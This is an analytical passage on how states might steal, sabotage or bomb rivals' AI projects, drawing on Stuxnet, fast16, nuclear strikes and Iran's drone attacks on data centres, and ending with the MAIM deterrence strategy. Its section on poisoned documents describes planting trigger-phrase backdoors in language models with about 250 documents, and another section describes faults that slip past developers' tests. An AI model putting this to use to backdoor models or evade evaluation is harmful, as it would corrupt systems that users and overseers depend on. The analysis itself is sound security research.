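Theft is also worth more if the developer withholds some of the model's abilities from the public. A company may keep a model for its own staff, or let only selected customers use it for hacking. An open model with the average lag is then a poor substitute, because Epoch AI measured that lag on models that outsiders can test. An intelligence agency that had a much better hacking model for even a month could use it to break into networks and keep that access long after an equal model became available. The agency could also study the weights to find inputs that make the model misbehave. Those inputs would work against legitimate users for as long as they kept using that version, even if the theft gave the agency no head start.

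## Covert sabotage of computers and equipment

Sabotaging a rival's AI project could gain a state a few months on that rival, the same as stealing its model would. The cause of the damage has to stay hidden, because a victim who recognises sabotage can usually find the fault and repair it. The two best-documented examples of covert sabotage are Stuxnet, which broke machines at an Iranian uranium plant, and fast16, which made computers give engineers wrong answers.

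### Stuxnet at Natanz

Iran enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, tall tubes that spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 gathers near the wall. At its Natanz plant, it ran them in groups of 164 called cascades. A centrifuge that spins too fast breaks, and the shock can destroy others in the same cascade.

President George W. Bush faced Israeli pressure to strike the plant and doubted that negotiations would stop Iran. American officials offered him a hacking operation as a third option, and American and Israeli agencies spent years preparing it, according to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), whose account draws mostly on journalists' investigations. Neither government has formally admitted responsibility.

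The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so Stuxnet had to get in on a removable drive, perhaps carried by an employee who didn't know it was there. An early version closed the valves that fed gas to the centrifuges. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), this version was apparently active by late 2007 and attacked six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant. Closing the valves raised the gas pressure, so Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* calls this an overpressure attack. The security firm Symantec found that the code also took snapshots of the system during normal operation.

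A later version of Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes the sequence. The machines normally spun at up to 1,064 revolutions a second. For 15 minutes Stuxnet drove them towards 1,410, about the speed at which the aluminium rotor flies apart. It then left them alone for 27 days, slowed them sharply for 50 minutes, returned them to normal speed, and began again after another 27 days. It also switched off the warnings that would have alerted operators. Meanwhile, Aanonsen writes, the control room displayed readings that Stuxnet had recorded weeks earlier, and the plant's managers blamed human error.

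### The disputed delay

Albright and colleagues used reports from international inspectors, who visited the plant regularly. They concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, roughly one in nine of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Even without sabotage, up to 10 percent of IR-1s, the model Iran used, broke each year. They also considered faulty parts as an explanation, and could not confirm that the plant used the two makes of motor controller that Stuxnet searched for. But Stuxnet's code contained almost exactly the IR-1's normal speed, which would be a strange coincidence if the target were something else.

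Despite the losses, the plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months. Iran seems to have lost mainly machines that were not producing anything at the time. According to the inspectors' figures, Iran was feeding gas to only 24 cascades in November 2009, fewer than half of those installed, and to 23 at the end of January 2010. In the section with the heaviest damage, the number of cascades enriching uranium stayed at six, while the number under vacuum without gas fell from 12 to one. Iran needed more gas for the same output afterwards, which may mean that the surviving machines worked less well.

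Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme vary widely. The Russian security firm Kaspersky said it might have set Iran back five years or more, while American officials told The New York Times in 2012 that the delay was 18 months to two years. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) found only circumstantial evidence of a serious setback. Barzashka accepted that output might have grown faster without Stuxnet but saw no sign of a reversal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* reports her argument that Iran benefited overall, because it learned to protect its plants and the world wrongly believed the programme was crippled.

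Kaspersky's figure is not credible. Albright and Stricker judged in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that Iran had largely recovered by the end of that year. The delay was therefore at most about two years, and it must have been shorter because the plant kept producing in the meantime. Barzashka's claim of a net benefit also goes too far, because Iran's advances drew much heavier sanctions from the UN and the European Union in 2010 and 2012. Her point about protection is stronger, because the same method would have been much harder to use again.

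The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2013 that Stuxnet's complexity showed that cyber operations slightly strengthen powerful states against weak ones. The United States and China are both powerful enough to mount such an operation, so his argument gives neither much reason to feel safe from the other. Retaliation can also be simpler than the original attack. In August 2012 malicious software erased data on about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and American officials blamed Iran.

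### fast16 and the wrong answers

In April 2026 two researchers at the security firm SentinelOne, Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, described fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that nobody had previously analysed in public. It changed engineering simulation software so that certain calculations came out wrong. Engineers use such software to calculate how a structure behaves in an explosion or how water moves along a coast.

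An engineer who doubts a result will often repeat the calculation on a second computer. fast16 copied itself across the network through weak passwords, so the second computer would give the same wrong answer. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the researchers as saying the attackers wanted "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility".

These findings come from fast16's code, and Reversemode (2026), a security researcher's site, separately analysed the part that alters physics simulations. Researchers cannot tell from the code exactly which software it attacked. SentinelOne named three likely candidates: LS-DYNA, PKPM and MOHID. But SecurityWeek reports that SentinelOne had not found the particular program files that fast16 was written to change. No one has shown that a wrong calculation led to a failed design or a broken machine.

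A state probably sponsored fast16. A criminal would have had little to gain from spoiling a physics simulation, and Security Affairs' *Fast16* describes signs of a long and well-funded development effort. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls the program "probably US in origin" and treats its use against Iran as fact. The name fast16 appears in a file that leaked from the NSA in 2017. The file contained instructions for the agency's hackers on how to react to other software they found on a target's computer, and the instruction for fast16 was to carry on. This suggests that the NSA recognised the program and did not consider it a threat, but that would also be true if an ally had made it.

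The evidence for an Iranian target is weaker. Iranian scientists publicly acknowledged using LS-DYNA, and there is evidence of its use in nuclear weapons work. But engineers all over the world use LS-DYNA, and PKPM is a Chinese program for designing buildings. Reversemode calls the Iranian link plausible, and the public evidence supports little more than that.

*A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security firm Antiy, praises SentinelOne's technical work but says the timing of its publication served an American campaign to intimidate opponents in the Middle East. The paper makes a better objection to the claim that fast16 moved the start of state cyber sabotage from 2010 back to 2005. Stuxnet was apparently in use by 2007, so the two programs are considerably less than five years apart.

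### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that covert cyber operations trade off speed, intensity and control. Hackers depend on flaws in a system that somebody else designed and runs. If they act quickly, they have less time to learn how it works, so they may do too little damage or the wrong kind. Doing more damage takes longer to prepare and increases the risk that the victim notices or the effects spread. Maschmeyer concluded that such operations tend to be "too slow, too low in intensity, or too unreliable" to be of much use (quoted in Aanonsen). He later added secrecy as a fourth aim that conflicts with the other three.

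Stuxnet took years to prepare, broke about a ninth of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, and spread far beyond the plant. The early version attacked only a third of the cascades in a section, which the Institute for Science and International Security thinks may have kept operators from becoming suspicious. The later version had more ways of spreading, and a Belarusian security firm discovered it in 2010.

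Whether fast16 fits is less clear. Its developers seem to have kept good control, since the program checked for certain security software before it started (Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*) and escaped public notice for some twenty years. It was probably slow, because a wrong calculation does no harm until engineers act on it. Its intensity is unknown. Fast16 was far more effective than Maschmeyer would expect if a weapons laboratory spent years on a design that could never work, but it may have achieved nothing if the engineers noticed that the results disagreed with their experiments. Without a spy in the laboratory, even the sponsor might not know which happened.

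The known cases may also exaggerate the trade-off, because sabotage that was quick, destructive and well controlled might still be mistaken for an accident. Jason Healey, another specialist in cyber conflict, accepts that the trade-off exists but thinks Maschmeyer underrates what states could do. In Aanonsen's summary, Healey argues that one operation can hit many systems at once, that repeated operations add up, and that states have so far avoided higher-stakes operations. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI might take risks it had not taken before.

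The pace of change in AI would be a particular problem for saboteurs. Natanz kept the same machines for years, while a training run may last three months and the next one may use different chips and software. A saboteur who starts preparing when a run begins will probably miss it. The operation would have to target something that lasts from one run to the next, or use access gained beforehand.

### A crash and a hidden fault

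The simplest way to disturb a training run is to stop it, but a crash destroys only the work done since the developer last saved a copy of the model, perhaps an hour's worth. Crashes are also routine. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while it trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, and the machines still spent over 90 percent of the time on useful work. A saboteur's crashes would therefore be hard to notice but would do little damage. If each one lost an hour, it would take 2,160 of them to delay the developer by 90 days.

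A fault that lets the run continue can be far more expensive, because everything after it may be spoiled:

work lost = time when the developer finds the fault − time of the last clean copy

In this invented example, a run should take 90 days:

| What goes wrong | When the developer notices | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| The machines crash | At once | Up to an hour |
| A hidden fault begins on the first day | Day 10 | 10 days |
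| A hidden fault begins on day 60 | Day 90 | 30 days |
| A hidden fault begins on the first day | Day 90 | 90 days |

The last row is a worst case. Further training can sometimes correct a fault, and researchers learn something even from a spoiled run. But a developer who can't tell when the fault began may have to go back further than necessary, and one who doesn't keep old copies of the model may have to start again.

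### What testing would catch

Developers already have commercial reasons to look for such faults. They train small models to predict how quickly a large one should improve, and investigate if the large model falls behind the prediction. They can also test saved copies of the model every few days, check that the data and code match the approved versions, and repeat a sample of the calculations on another computer. As fast16 showed, that computer needs software from a separate source, or it may carry the same fault.

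Frequent testing makes an AI model hard to sabotage, because a fault that makes the model much worse will show up in the tests, and one too small to show up will usually do little damage. The operators at Natanz relied on readings that Stuxnet controlled, but an AI developer can copy the model to a clean computer and check how well it answers questions there.

Some faults would still go undetected. Certain abilities, such as carrying out a long task alone, may be hard to measure until the final stages of training, and tests are poor at finding behaviour that appears only under conditions the tester has not thought of. A small loss of efficiency might also never attract attention. If a fault wasted 5 percent of a developer's computing in every run, the developer would lose the equivalent of about 18 days a year, but engineers might blame the normal inefficiency of a complicated system. Stuxnet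 similarly broke centrifuges at a rate that Iranian engineers could mistake for bad luck.

### Poisoned documents

Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor. An outsider may be able to plant one without entering the developer's network, because developers train large models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Poisoning a model means slipping documents that teach it something harmful into this text.

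Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training text to poison it, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

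The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to control about 0.27 percent of a typical training dataset, roughly 1,700 times that share.

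They found the same pattern in a later stage of training, when developers teach a model how to respond to users. There the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. Its success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results do not show that an attack on a frontier model would succeed. Frontier models have many more than 13 billion parameters, and the pattern may not continue at that scale. Souly and colleagues tried only simple behaviours, and a subtler one, such as writing insecure code for one customer, might need many more documents. They did not test whether a backdoor planted early survives the later training that a commercial model receives. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. A real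 attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

A backdoor of this kind leaves the model as good as before until somebody uses the trigger phrase, so it does not help a state that wants to slow a rival. It would be more useful against an army or a ministry that had come to rely on the model. A state that poisoned documents on the public web also could not target a single company, and it might affect its own country's models.

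Russia may have tried something cruder. A network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda has published millions of articles, which some researchers suspect are meant for AI systems to read. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. A later academic study found a much lower rate and suggested that the chatbots mostly repeated the claims when a web search turned up few other sources, which would mean the models had not absorbed them in training. Even if they had, the purpose would be to spread propaganda, and it would not disrupt the developers' work.

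### Access prepared in power grids

A state can avoid the problem of speed by breaking into networks years before it needs to act. In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese government, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Its targets included energy, water, transport and communications systems. Many of the targets had little value for espionage, so the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. At a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, the intruders stayed for more than 300 days.

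Beijing denies this, and China's virus-response centre has called Volt Typhoon an American fabrication. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting and linked them to American support for Taiwan. The United States appears to do the same. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American hackers had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid. None of this access is yet publicly known to have caused a blackout in the United States or Russia.

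Russia has shown in Ukraine that hackers can turn off the power. In December 2015 its hackers took control of computers at three regional electricity companies and disconnected about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. They also flooded a company's call centre with calls so that customers could not report the failure. A year later, an attack on a substation near Kyiv cut power to part of the city for about an hour. In 2020, American prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence with both attacks.

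The second attack used much more advanced software but caused a shorter outage. The security firm Dragos later found that the hackers had also tried to disable protective equipment, apparently so that restoring the power would damage the grid. That part failed because of mistakes in the code. This further supports Maschmeyer's argument, since the more ambitious operation was also less reliable.

A power cut would interrupt a training run much as a crash does. A six-hour outage would set the run back by those six hours and up to an hour of unsaved work, or about 0.3 percent of a 90-day run. Damage to large transformers would be more serious because replacements can take months or years to arrive. Attacking the public grid would also affect homes and hospitals, so the victim might regard it as an attack on the country rather than on a company. A data centre's own power plant, if it has one,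 would be a more precise target, but an intruder with access to the regional grid may have no way into the plant.

### Claims about AI projects

Nobody has publicly documented a state sabotaging the training of an AI model. One of the closest allegations dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek restricted new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks on its services. A Chinese security company traced some of the attacks to IP addresses in the United States. It also found traffic from botnets, networks of hijacked devices that anyone can rent, so the addresses are weak evidence of who was behind the attacks. The attacks disrupted a public service, and there is no evidence that they affected DeepSeek's training.

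A proven case of sabotage might look much like one at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but with a government behind it. In 2024 the company dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of a research model, and sued him for eight million yuan (about $1.1 million). ByteDance said online rumours of tens of millions of dollars in damage were greatly exaggerated. Chinese media attributed his actions to a dispute over computing resources. If the company's account is right, a junior employee with ordinary access could do what an outside hacker might need months to prepare.

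As with theft, the lack of a known state case is only weak evidence that none has happened. But advocates of sabotage as a deterrent need to show more than that it may happen. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, describe AI projects as relatively easy to sabotage and include covert interference with training among the means. Stuxnet is poor evidence that such sabotage is easy. According to Symantec's *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, its creators combined several previously unknown software flaws with the first known program for hiding changes inside an industrial controller. They also needed detailed knowledge of the plant.

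Breaking into an AI developer may be easier than that, since its computers are connected to the internet and it uses software from many outside sources. Causing a long delay without anyone noticing would be harder, because the developer has saved copies, frequent tests and a strong commercial interest in finding out why a model is worse than expected. A saboteur could probably delay work by a few days or make it persistently less efficient. A hidden fault could ruin a whole training run, but there is no precedent for this, and a government could not count on it to stop a particular project at a particular time.

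Short delays matter more in AI than they did in Iran's nuclear programme. A loss of 90 days would use up most of a four-month lead. But Iran's enrichment depended almost entirely on Natanz, whereas the United States has several frontier developers, and sabotage of one would leave the others free to continue. These developers all depend, however, on some of the same widely used software and on TSMC's factories. Chinese developers rely on much of the same software, so a hidden fault in it could spoil their training runs as well.

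## Physical attack on laboratories, scientists and data centres

Bomb damage is obvious at once, unlike the damage from covert sabotage, but the victim may still need years to repair it. The attacker has to know which building matters, be able to reach it, and accept the risk of retaliation. States rarely carry out such attacks outside a war, and until 2026 nearly all the evidence came from nuclear programmes.

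### Heavy water and Heisenberg

During the Second World War, German physicists planned a reactor that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow neutrons. Their only large source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. The first British attempt to destroy it, in November 1942, failed when two gliders crashed. The Germans executed the survivors. On the night of 27 February 1943, a small party of British-trained Norwegian commandos got into the basement, blew up the heavy-water equipment and about 500 kilograms of heavy water, and escaped without firing a shot.

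The Germans had the plant running again within months. In November more than 140 American bombers attacked it. The raid killed about 20 Norwegians and barely damaged the heavy-water equipment, but it convinced the Germans to move the remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry that was carrying it, and 18 people died.

Kurt Diebner, one of the leading German physicists, said after the war that losing the Norwegian heavy water was the main reason Germany never got a reactor to work. But the German army had already concluded in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. The attacks on the Norwegian supply therefore probably delayed a reactor rather than preventing a bomb. They caused that delay because Germany had no second heavy water plant.

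The Allies did not know how far behind Germany's atomic bomb programme was. *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025) describes how the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence service, sent the former baseball player Moe Berg to a lecture by Werner Heisenberg in Zurich in December 1944. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to shoot Heisenberg if he suggested that the programme was succeeding. Heisenberg did not, and afterwards told Berg gloomily that the war was all but lost. Berg might have killed him if he had misunderstood a remark, even though Germany was nowhere near building a bomb.

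### Osirak and Al Kibar

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and the UN Security Council condemned it unanimously. France discussed rebuilding the reactor but never did.

Kreps and Fuhrmann found in *Attacking the Atom* (2011) that such raids had sometimes delayed a country's progress towards nuclear weapons, but only modestly. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor also did harm. In her account, Iraqi scientists were exploring nuclear weapons before the raid, but Iraq had no organised programme to build them. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium in quantity, and French technicians and international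 inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. After the raid, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and put him to work on a secret programme to enrich uranium. This was a slower and harder route to a bomb, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build one.

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000. Some of his later claims about Iraqi weapons proved false, so his numbers may be unreliable, but other evidence also shows that the programme expanded greatly.

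The main objection to Braut-Hegghammer's reading is that Saddam already wanted a bomb. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, found that in the late 1970s he described nuclear weapons as cover for a conventional war against Israel. The war with Iran, which began in 1980, gave Iraq another reason to want them. If Israel had left Osirak alone, Iraq might have pursued plutonium and enriched uranium at the same time. A larger programme also did not necessarily progress faster, since Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the raid.

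Braut-Hegghammer's account of what changed in 1981 is well supported, because the secret programme followed the raid so quickly. It is much harder to establish whether Iraq got closer to a bomb than it would have without the raid. The raid clearly made the programme more difficult to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, American planners knew about only part of it, so their bombers missed many of the sites. UN inspectors found and dismantled most of the programme after the war.

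Syria responded very differently to a similar attack. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later judged that it was very likely a reactor, and American officials said North Korea had helped to build it. Israel did not admit the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared away the ruins and is not known to have resumed the work. It had relied on foreign help and had far fewer specialists than Iraq, and a civil war began there in 2011.

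### The killing of Iranian scientists

Between 2010 and 2012 assassins, mostly using bombs, killed four Iranians whose work was linked to the nuclear programme. On a road outside Tehran in November 2020, a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier work on nuclear weapons. Israel did not claim responsibility, but Rehman writes that its role was "in little doubt". Israel openly killed more scientists when it bombed Iran in June 2025, at least 14 according to its ambassador in Paris. One of them, Fereydoon Abbasi, had survived a car bomb in 2010 and gone on to head Iran's atomic energy agency.

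The killings of its nuclear scientists did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death, the Iranian parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20 percent and restricted inspections. Iran reached 60 percent in April 2021, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. The American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement had already weakened the limits on the programme, so the killings were only one cause of the increase in enrichment. They may have done more damage to weapon design, which depends on the tacit knowledge of fewer people, but there is no reliable public estimate of the delay.

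Rehman fears that a rival such as China might one day abduct or harm leading AI scientists in the United States. He reasons that a few exceptional people have often driven technical change. A few people may make the discoveries, but in AI the knowledge spreads quickly afterwards because researchers publish and move between competing companies. Killing a dozen researchers might frighten others into leaving the field, but thousands of people would still know how to train a frontier model. No state is publicly known to have killed anyone for working on AI.

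### The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants

Israel began a 12-day air campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June and dropped 14 of its largest conventional bombs, 12 of them on Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except possibly one at Isfahan, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). IAEA inspectors were due to visit the Isfahan plant for the first time on the day the bombing began, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

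Donald Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" their targets. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Outsiders cannot tell which estimate is right, because Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). That is enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. The strikes destroyed many of the enrichment machines, but the uranium apparently survived. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought in April 2026 that most of it was probably still at Isfahan, as Iran International's *Majority of Iran’s highly enriched uranium likely still at Isfahan site*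 (2026) reports.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, about eight months after their first campaign ended, again saying they wanted to stop it from building nuclear weapons. The war that followed has killed at least 8,000 people, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. At Natanz, the IAEA could see new damage to the entrance buildings but no further effect on the underground plant, which the 2025 strikes had already wrecked. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still asking Iran to readmit inspectors (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

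It is too early to say whether Iran will follow Iraq's path after 1981. The strikes destroyed far more equipment than the Osirak raid did, but they also ended the inspections that would have shown what remained. An attacker that does not know what is left may feel it has to keep attacking.

### Drones against cloud data centres

In 2026, Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. Before dawn on 1 March, its drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. A nearby strike damaged a third Amazon data centre, in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

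Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf started fires, and the water used to fight them did more damage. The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps failed across the region.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and cooling, so that one zone can take over if another fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that Iran knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, more than standard recovery plans allowed for. When an enemy targets all the zones, their failures are not independent. If they were independent, and each zone had a 1 percent chance of a long failure in any year, the chance of losing at least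 two of the three would be only about 3 in 10,000.

Repairs took far longer than AWS first expected:

| Date in 2026 | Events and repair estimates |
|---|---|
| 1 March | AWS expects recovery in the UAE to take at least a day |
| April | A second zone in Bahrain fails, and the whole region goes offline |
| 30 April | AWS expects repairs in the UAE to take several months |
| July | Iran strikes sites in Bahrain again |
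| 15 September | AWS gives up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones |

The first estimate comes from 404 Media and the second from Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that more than 130 AWS services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and that AWS had restored only five at each location. Both totals exceed the original 60, so AWS may have changed how it counted, or the outage may have spread. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere before the losses became permanent, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

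### Iran's reasons

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to "identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. But American rules normally keep military data in the United States or on its bases (Georgia Tech 2026), so the Gulf sites may have held none of it. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they did, and suggests that Iran also wanted to scare off investors and disrupt daily life.

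Both sides attacked data centres. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck one belonging to Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah. On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 American companies as "legitimate targets", according to Simanjuntak. The Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day. Iranian state media then claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

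In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired cruise missiles at Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain and claimed to have destroyed the target. They called the attack a response to American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant at Darkhovin (Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026)). Satellite images confirmed damage at two sites but not its extent (Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*). Nearly all AWS services in Bahrain had been down since April, so the missiles can have done little to disrupt American operations, and retaliation is the more convincing explanation for the attack.

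These attacks are limited evidence of how states would act in a contest over AI. The data centres ran ordinary cloud services, and there is no public evidence that anyone was training a frontier model in them. Iran was already at war with the United States and was also firing at airports, hotels and oil facilities. It fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE alone. Georgia Tech suggests that Iran may have hit the data centres simply because they were easy to hit. An unprovoked strike on a laboratory in California or Beijing would be a far more serious decision, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

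The attacks do show that a government at war may treat a commercial data centre as a military target and can put it out of action for months with cheap weapons. RUSI explains that a site with both civilian and military users can be a lawful target, but only if the expected military benefit outweighs the civilian harm. An attacker can rarely know who is using a cloud company's machines, and the companies don't publish lists of their users. An attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians when a data centre serves both the economy and military purposes, so the Iranian news agency Mehr goes too far when it argues in *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* that such a data centre no longer has the immunity of a civilian facility.

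### Data centres and enrichment plants as targets

A data centre is easier to damage than a buried enrichment plant, but destroying one may do less to stop the owner's work:

| | Uranium enrichment plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Size and visibility | Large, but some countries have kept one hidden for years | Usually larger, with a known address and heavy power connections |
| Protection | Iran's main plants are underground | Usually above ground, with cooling equipment and generators exposed |
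| Number | Only a few in most countries | Many, belonging to several companies |
| Replacement | Specialised machines that few countries can make or buy | Months or years to rebuild, but the owner can rent compute elsewhere |
| What can survive | Enriched uranium stored in tunnels, and the staff's knowledge | Weights, code and data copied to other sites, and the staff's knowledge |

Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that destroying some of the chillers can take a data centre "fully offline". An attacker therefore doesn't need to reach the chips. An insurer quoted in Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) says owners can do little to harden such a building against bombs. AI sites also concentrate much more money in one place than the cloud sites that Iran hit. Hindustan Times puts the cost of AI sites at $50 billion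 or more per gigawatt of capacity.

How much a strike delays a training run depends on how much compute the developer has left. Suppose a run is spread evenly over N equal sites and has R days to go when an attacker destroys k of them. If the rest carry on at the same speed:

delay = R × k ÷ (N − k)

With 45 days left in a training run across five sites, losing one site delays the run by about 11 days, and losing four delays it by 180. If the developer has only one site, losing it stops the run until the developer finds other chips. These estimates leave out the time needed to reorganise the work, which could be considerable, and the compute that the developer could rent or take from its paying customers. An attacker trying to stop all American frontier developers would have to destroy a large share of the country's data centres, which would mean a major war.

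The weights should survive if the developer keeps copies elsewhere, and a file of about a terabyte is easy to copy. AWS permanently lost only data that customers had stored nowhere else. The same thing happened in peacetime in 2021, when a fire at a large data centre in Strasbourg destroyed data whose backups were in the same building, as DW reports. A developer that kept its only backups in the building where it was training a model could lose months of work. If it had copies elsewhere, it would mainly lose the chips, and with them the capacity to train new models and serve customers.

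TSMC's factories in Taiwan resemble the plant at Vemork more closely than any data centre does, because most AI developers depend on them and nobody could quickly replace them. Destroying them would take longer to have an effect, since chips already in use would keep working for several years. It would also hurt the attacker if its own companies used chips made there.

The Gulf states still plan to become AI centres. Work on more than $100 billion worth of projects has generally continued despite higher insurance costs and new Iranian threats in October, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Emirati officials have discussed drone defences and underground data centres, and are considering splitting a planned five-gigawatt AI campus into a network of sites across the country. Iran would then have to hit many places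 to do the same damage. But a large training run works best when its chips are close together, so splitting the campus would make it less convenient for training frontier models.

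## Threatening sabotage to stop a rival's AI project

If a government can damage a rival's AI project, the threat alone might persuade the rival to hold back. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

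The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. But under MAIM a state attacks first, to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack.

### Premises and steps

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that a state with sole control of such a system could overpower all the others, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival, and no promise of peaceful use would reassure them. The argument also assumes that rivals could stop the project, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

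*Superintelligence Strategy* warns most strongly about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. This might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

Their paper describes a series of increasingly drastic responses:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data, the weights or the training run, much as Stuxnet secretly broke Iran's centrifuges.
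3. Hackers openly attack the power supply or cooling of data centres.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres, a step the paper considers probably unnecessary.
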